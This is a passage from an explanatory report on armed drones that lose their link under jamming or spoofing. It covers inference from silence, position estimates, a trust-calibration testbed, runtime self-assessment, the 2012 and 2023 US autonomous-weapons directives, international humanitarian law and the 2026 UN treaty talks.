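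By the last rule, if three drones watch a road and at most two can break down, silence from all three means the road is clear. But the rule holds only if messages from working senders get through. One jammer can block messages from all three drones, and then their silence doesn't show that the road is clear. The underwater scheme has the same weakness, because a lost report of a new path looks like no change.

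An operator can infer more from a drone's silence when messages normally get through. Suppose that 80% of drones are still working ten minutes into a flight. If a working drone gets its message through 95% of the time, a silent drone has a 17% chance of still working. If jamming blocks 98% of messages, that chance is almost 80%.

Crews can draw a more reliable conclusion from silence if permission to attack expires after a set time. Under the invented 60-second rule, a crew that selects a gun at 14:00 and makes no new selection knows that a working drone has no permission to attack after 14:01, whatever happens to the messages. The drone must keep time with its own clock, because a spoofer could change the time carried by satellite signals. The rule also works only if the software obeys it, which is a good reason to chart permissions in testing.

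### Estimating what the drone is doing

A crew that loses contact with a drone can estimate its position from its last report and its instructions. If the drone flies at 100 km/h and its speed is uncertain by 5%, the estimate is about 80 metres out after one minute and 800 metres out after ten. But if the crew doesn't know whether the drone carried on or turned back, the two possible positions are 33 km apart after ten minutes. Knowing which of these the drone was instructed to do therefore improves the estimate far more than knowing its exact speed.

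Robot teams already use estimates like this. In *Robust Online Epistemic Replanning of Multi-Robot Missions* (2024), each robot starts from the last state it shared with a missing teammate and projects that teammate's movements under a limited set of expected behaviours. A robot that malfunctions follows the closest of these behaviours so that its teammates can still predict where it will be.

*Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (Reasoner and Bezzo, 2026) describes robots that predict where their teammates are and also estimate what those teammates believe about them. If a robot meets a teammate far from where it expected, it infers that the teammate has probably found something and revises its plan. In simulations and physical experiments, these teams consistently finished sooner than teams whose robots only predicted where the others were.

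The robots could correct their estimates when they met. A crew with no view of its drone can't correct its estimate, so the estimate gets steadily less certain. A display should show this, for example as a growing area for each possible behaviour, because a single dot on a map would wrongly suggest that the crew was still in contact with the drone.

### Reconstructing the mission afterwards

If a drone comes back, investigators can replay its sensor data through the same software version and check whether it makes the same decisions. If the drone exploded, they have only its last messages, the impact site and any recordings of the jamming. Several sequences of events may fit that evidence, so investigators should report the range of possibilities instead of choosing the most plausible one.

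To correct its success rate for missing drones, a unit could pick 10 of the 40 silent missions at random and inspect the targets. If 5 of them succeeded, the unit can estimate that 20 of the 40 did, which brings the total to 74 out of 100. Because the sample is small, the true total could be anywhere from about 62 to 86, which is still narrower than the range of 54 to 94 without the sample.

If scouts can't reach every target equally easily, the unit can weight the results. For example, if scouts inspect half the targets on open ground but only a tenth of those in woods, each inspected mission on open ground should count as two and each one in woods as ten. Weighting fails if scouts can never inspect some kind of target, such as one deep behind enemy lines.

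### Comparing trust with trustworthiness: CRiDiT

CRiDiT (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust) is a testbed that estimates how much a person trusts a machine and how trustworthy the machine is. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tested it on a chatbot that helped with hiring, financial and legal tasks. The test recorded 144 steps from 15 participants.

The software calculates the gap as:

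gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

Both estimates ran from 0 to 1. The human estimate depended mainly on whether the person accepted the chatbot's answers, and partly on the person's ratings. For the machine estimate, an observer scored events such as errors and corrections by hand, and the software combined the scores. If the human estimate exceeded the machine estimate by more than a set threshold, this counted as overtrust. If it was lower by more than the same amount, this counted as undertrust. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. Crossing it triggered a warning, and the observer could also prompt the chatbot to explain or correct itself.

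The test exposed several faults in this arrangement. The machine's estimate started at 0.925, its model's score on a general benchmark, while the human estimates started between 0.54 and 0.75. Every session therefore began with a finding of undertrust, before anyone had used the chatbot. The gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the fewest crossings, because their gaps happened to be smaller.

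The warnings had little effect. When people overtrusted the chatbot, a warning alone left their estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. Their trust also did not change after 16 of the 25 times the chatbot got worse.

Explanations that added information without correcting anything raised human trust in 7 of 10 cases, although the answers were no more accurate. At steps where people trusted the system too much, corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness all six times the observer used them, while these explanations narrowed it only one time in four. But the scoring counted every correction as evidence of trustworthiness, so the gap could close even when the person's trust rose. The observer also chose when to intervene, and the samples were very small, so the results can't show which response works best.

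To work without a link, CRiDiT would need to keep adjusting its estimate of the machine's trustworthiness while the link was down. Suppose the last estimates before jamming were 0.78 for the crew's trust and 0.80 for the drone's trustworthiness. If spoofing then cut the drone's true trustworthiness to 0.50, the display would still show a gap (trust minus trustworthiness) of −0.02, although the real gap was 0.28. The software would have to start from success rates for the current conditions and increase the estimate's uncertainty as time passed.

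A single trust score would hide uncertainty about the machine. CRiDiT calculates trustworthiness as the midpoint between the share of evidence in the machine's favour and the share that doesn't count against it. If those shares are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.5, the same as for a drone known to fail half the time. The crew should see both shares, and should see any warning before launch because they may be unable to respond afterwards.

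The testbed's logs had the wrong threshold for four of the 15 sessions, so Ding and colleagues had to recalculate the results. The software also recorded each intervention at the same moment as the estimate it changed, which made their effects hard to separate. A drone's log should therefore give each entry its own timestamp and include the rules in force.

### Is it enough to trust the launch?

A crew that may lose contact with its drone can reasonably trust a particular launch rather than the drone in general. It decides to send this drone against this target, under stated conditions and limits. It can check most of these beforehand, and it may approve one launch and refuse another an hour later when snow begins to fall. Benk and Sokol similarly describe delegation as a strategy that people often choose before the situation arises. But they also object that trust calibration needs a stable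 reference point, and in war the conditions can change after launch.

The crew can allow for some of that change in advance. Suppose jamming has a 1% chance of starting in each minute of flight, and any jamming cuts the success rate from 90% to 50%. The chance of success is then 86% for a ten-minute flight, 80% for half an hour and 72% for an hour. A commander who insists on 70% could approve flights of up to about 69 minutes, so the decision to launch has to include a time limit.

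The drone can also revise its forecast on the way. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) had a simulated delivery robot compare what it saw with what its model had predicted. If the observation was among the least likely 5% under the model, the robot simulated the rest of the journey again and could choose a different destination.

The robot made 100 delivery attempts with each method. When the obstacles stayed put, the surprise test did no better than a single forecast at the start. When they moved after ten steps, it led to significantly more deliveries. But the robot's sensors gave true readings and its model of its own movement was exactly right, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch a slow spoofing attack, which might never produce a surprising observation.

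Trusting the launch therefore works for changes that the drone can detect and has a safe response to, such as the start of jamming. The crew is also trusting the surprise test and the fallback, so it should know how both performed in trials. Trusting the launch doesn't work for changes the drone can't detect, such as a ceasefire, because the drone's forecast of success will stay high. Only a limit set beforehand, such as the expiry of its permission to attack, can then stop the drone.

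## What do laws and military rules require when no one can intervene?

Laws and military rules deal with lost contact mainly by regulating what people do before launch. They cover how engineers design and test a weapon, who approves it and what limits a commander sets. The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests, training and procedures must also provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.

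The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists include degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as software errors and human mistakes. If a decoy or a false position leads a US drone to attack a harvester, that counts as a failure under the directive even though the enemy caused it.

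US forces must minimise such failures. Under the directive, this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the people who approve a weapon have to choose one.

### When must a weapon stop?

A weapon must complete its engagements within the time frame, geographic area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. If the link is also down, the weapon can't receive that input, so it must end the engagement.

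Losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. If an operator selects the gun and the link drops ten seconds later, the imaginary drone may finish its attack, provided it stays inside the marked area and within the time limit. If the time limit expires first, the drone must break off the attack.

Spoofing can defeat the area limit, or any other boundary that depends on the drone knowing where it is. The directive addresses this only indirectly, by requiring AI in weapons to be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing. The protection this gives depends on the tests, and the Pentagon's test manual sets no minimum strength for the interference used in those tests.

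The definitions also leave a gap when spoofing diverts a munition. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class of targets does not count as one. Homing munitions that switch on their sensors and lock on only after launch still count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that only the selected targets will be in view when the sensors switch on. If spoofing has diverted the munition, its sensor may switch on over a different area. The munition still meets the definition, but the procedure no longer protects whatever is in that area.

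The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including by wire. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact therefore appears to fall outside it. The directive also excludes mines and unarmed drones.

### Is a human in the loop compulsory?

The US directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets with no further operator input. Contrary to what people often believe, US policy therefore does not require a human in the loop, which usually means a person who approves each attack. People might exercise their judgement over such weapons by choosing the type of target, setting the area and deciding to launch. The directive's glossary does not define what level of judgement is "appropriate".

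Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. One exception covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if none of their modes is meant to be autonomous.

The exception for supervised weapons is hard to apply to a weapon that relies on a remote link. The exception requires that operators be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails. The listed causes of failure include jamming, so a remote weapon that keeps attacking after its link drops doesn't seem to meet the definition. A ship's gun meets it more easily, because someone aboard can switch it off without a radio.

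An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. A new kind of spoofing could in principle require one, but only if the change is substantial, and the directive sets no standard for judging that. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

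### The rule about lost communications

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive contained an explicit rule about lost contact. Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms had to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

The 2023 edition does not contain this sentence, so it is a mistake to cite it as current policy. Several related rules changed as well:

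| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses contact | Design must prevent attacks on newly selected targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Weapon can't stay within the limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input before continuing | End it or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
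| Purpose of testing and training | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defensive weapons | May not select humans as targets | May select only equipment as targets |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the wording stricter for a jammed weapon. A drone can seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives, but it needs a reply to obtain any.

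Dropping the lost-communications rule has less practical effect than it first appears. The old rule was in a paragraph on weapons that could skip senior review, and weapons outside that paragraph could still go to senior officials for approval. The rule therefore seems to have been a condition for skipping that review, not an absolute ban. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to hunt for new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior review unless another exception applies.

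The remaining difference is in how the rules treat accidents. The 2012 rule required weapons to be designed so that they could not select new targets after losing their link. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do. If a software fault makes a jammed drone pick a new target, the drone can still count as semi-autonomous, though designers must reduce such faults to an acceptable level. A clear rule for lost contact would be easier to test, because testers could cut the link and check whether the drone selects a new target.

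### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. According to a letter from Senator Gallego's office (2026), the memorandum is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial or open-source AI.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, asking for answers by 26 June to six questions:

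1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use autonomous weapons incidents to cost the United States its access to allied territory?
3. How will it balance rapid adoption against manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
4. What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
5. How often do allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory?
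6. Who is responsible for limiting and responding to civilian harm?

Gallego is concerned that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. If spoofing sent an American drone into a village in an allied country, that country might close its bases to US forces. Lithuania has accused Russia of diverting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace, which suggests that this risk is realistic. None of the six questions specifically mentions lost communications, although jamming or spoofing could cause the incidents they describe.

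The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have revised the text without publishing it. The 2023 edition is the latest known version, and it is not publicly known whether a revision would bring back a rule about lost communications.

The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with plans for a new four-star command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The 2023 directive requires the heads of combatant commands to use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and operator training. If the new organisation becomes a combatant command and the revised directive keeps that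 duty, its commander will have to reconcile rapid changes to drones with test results from earlier versions.

### British and NATO principles

US allies have adopted similar principles in more general terms. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible military use of AI include reliability and governability. In Britain, JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, sets out how defence organisations should apply the ministry's ethical principles, which include reliability.

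Governability, which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, is also one of the AI principles in the US directive. When the link is down, only something on board, such as a runtime assurance monitor, can do this. A drone may therefore satisfy the principle for steering faults but not for recognition errors.

### Can a commander judge an attack at launch?

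International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, imposes three main duties on people who plan attacks:

- **Distinction:** They may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** They may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
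- **Precautions:** They must do what is feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

If an operator selects a gun as the target and the drone only follows it, the commander's legal task is much like that for a guided missile in flight. Under the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), software that locks on to a predefined target is not enough to make a weapon autonomous. A drone that has to find a gun by itself is the harder case, because nobody knows at launch which object it will attack or when.

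The ICRC argues that an attack by such a weapon begins when a person activates it, because that is the last point at which a human can judge whether the attack is lawful. It cites a treaty on mines, under which several of the usual rules on attacks apply when someone lays the mine. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins.

On this view, the commander must assess every possible strike across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. The assessment must include reasonably foreseeable changes after launch and how the weapon might react to spoofing, other countermeasures and weather. If the user can't sufficiently predict a weapon's effects, the ICRC compares using it to "blind firing".

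Some targets make this assessment much easier than others. A field gun is a military object by nature, so its legal status is fairly stable. A civilian truck borrowed by soldiers is a military objective only while its use contributes effectively to their operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Ten minutes later, the same truck may be carrying a family, and a weapon could recognise it correctly but attack it unlawfully.

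#### The argument that strict limits are enough

Commanders have always had to judge the effects of an attack in advance. An artillery crew can't recall a shell, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour before it arrives. The law requires commanders to make a reasonable judgement from the information available to them, not to predict the outcome with certainty. They can make such a judgement about an autonomous weapon before launch if they restrict it to a short period, a small area and an unmistakably military type of target. The ICRC accepts that this is possible under strict constraints, although it wants a treaty to make them binding.

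A short time limit can reduce uncertainty considerably. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a marked area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters after launch is:

- within one minute: 0.8%
- within ten minutes: 8%
- within an hour: 39%

A commander who has just checked that the area is empty has a much stronger case for a one-minute attack than for an hour-long search.

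Maps can also exclude known dangers. Suppose an area contains ten enemy guns, nine in empty fields and one next to a shelter with 30 civilians inside. If a strike on the tenth gun would kill everyone in the shelter, the average of three civilian deaths per gun could hide one grossly disproportionate attack among nine acceptable ones. The ICRC's approach requires every possible strike to be lawful, so the commander would have to exclude the tenth gun. A no-attack zone around the shelter does that while still allowing attacks on the other nine.

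Some states assess military advantage across an attack as a whole, and lawyers have long disagreed about how much can be counted together. Assessing advantage broadly is especially risky when a weapon is out of contact, because a commander could use the expected advantage from nine good strikes to justify a tenth that nobody would have approved on its own.

#### The argument that they are not

The main weakness of the case for strict limits is that the enemy can use spoofing to interfere with the limits, including the no-attack zone. Suppose the marked area is a square 4 km across, and a spoofer could move the drone 5 km in any direction undetected. The commander would then have to consider possible strikes across a square about 14 km wide, with roughly twelve times the area. Scouts may have checked the smaller square thoroughly but know very little about the rest.

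Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that this is a reason to improve navigation rather than reject all such weapons. A drone that checks its position against recognisable ground might detect the spoofing once it is 200 metres off course, and the commander could then allow for an error of that size. This argument holds if tests in similar conditions support the 200-metre figure. Over open water or fresh snow, where camera matching fails, the commander may have to assess the larger area or choose another weapon.

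The duty to cancel an attack raises a separate problem, because a crew may learn from a scout that children have entered the field but be unable to call off the drone. Supporters of bounded use can answer that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that a shell cannot be recalled either. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a drone might search for an hour. The commander also chose the weapon, and if a fibre-optic drone could do the same job and let the operator break off the attack, the duty to take precautions when choosing a weapon could require the commander to use it.

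Opponents also argue that a machine can't make the necessary judgement when circumstances change. A soldier raising both arms to surrender may look to a sensor much like one preparing to fire. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Allowing the drone to target only guns reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the gun's crew may have surrendered and be standing beside it.

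#### How certain must the commander be?

Much of the disagreement is about how certain a commander must be. The ICRC's paper includes a very demanding standard that commanders must ensure "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Elsewhere it refers to changes that are reasonably foreseeable and to users being "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate.

In an earlier example, scouts narrowed a search to 50 objects, and the recogniser was right in 9 of 11 detections. If the other two were harvesters, a strict reading would forbid the launch. A commander could not easily defend the launch under a looser reading either, because two attacks on civilian objects would be expected. The same recogniser could be acceptable in an area with no civilian vehicles, where false alarms would come only from rocks and wrecks.

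The ICRC doubts that commanders can anticipate the effects of complex machine-learning swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities. It concludes that such swarms would likely be indiscriminate by nature. That seems too broad, because commanders also know only roughly where an artillery shell will land. The quality of their evidence for the probabilities, under the conditions they expect, matters more. Gunners have measured the scatter of their shells over many firings, but commanders can learn little from a swarm's record without jamming about the errors it will make under a new kind of jamming.

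Strict limits can therefore be enough for cases such as a brief attack on guns in an area without civilians, using navigation that crews have tested against spoofing. It is much less clear that they are enough for a long search among civilian vehicles. Oktenli's proposal, under which a weapon that loses permission to attack must meet conditions to regain it, could help enforce these limits during flight, but someone still has to judge before launch whether the limits are narrow enough.

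### The UN talks on a treaty

Since 2021, the ICRC has called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the weapons that would remain legal, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use, along with effective human supervision. In its 2026 paper, it adds that a weapon should destroy or neutralise itself where necessary. This would provide a way to stop a weapon that has lost contact, although a drone that destroys itself over a village could still hurt people below.

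Governments discuss such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The place of predictability in the talks has been uncertain. According to the *CCW Report*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, some participants at a meeting before the March 2026 session complained that the draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation said states should prohibit unpredictable systems.

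The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Decisions need consensus among the 128 member states, and the United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

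*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty, reports that delegates argued over wording until the early hours of the final Saturday. At about 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

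The outcome still goes a little further than the group's earlier task. Governments had asked their expert group to consider and formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The group must now develop a full instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Jurist reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

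Løvold argues that the decision lets either Russia or the United States veto binding rules later, and that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. The consensus rule supports the first point. A treaty outside the convention could avoid the veto, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, which might include those with the most advanced autonomous weapons. Their commanders would still have to follow existing humanitarian law, including when a weapon has lost contact.
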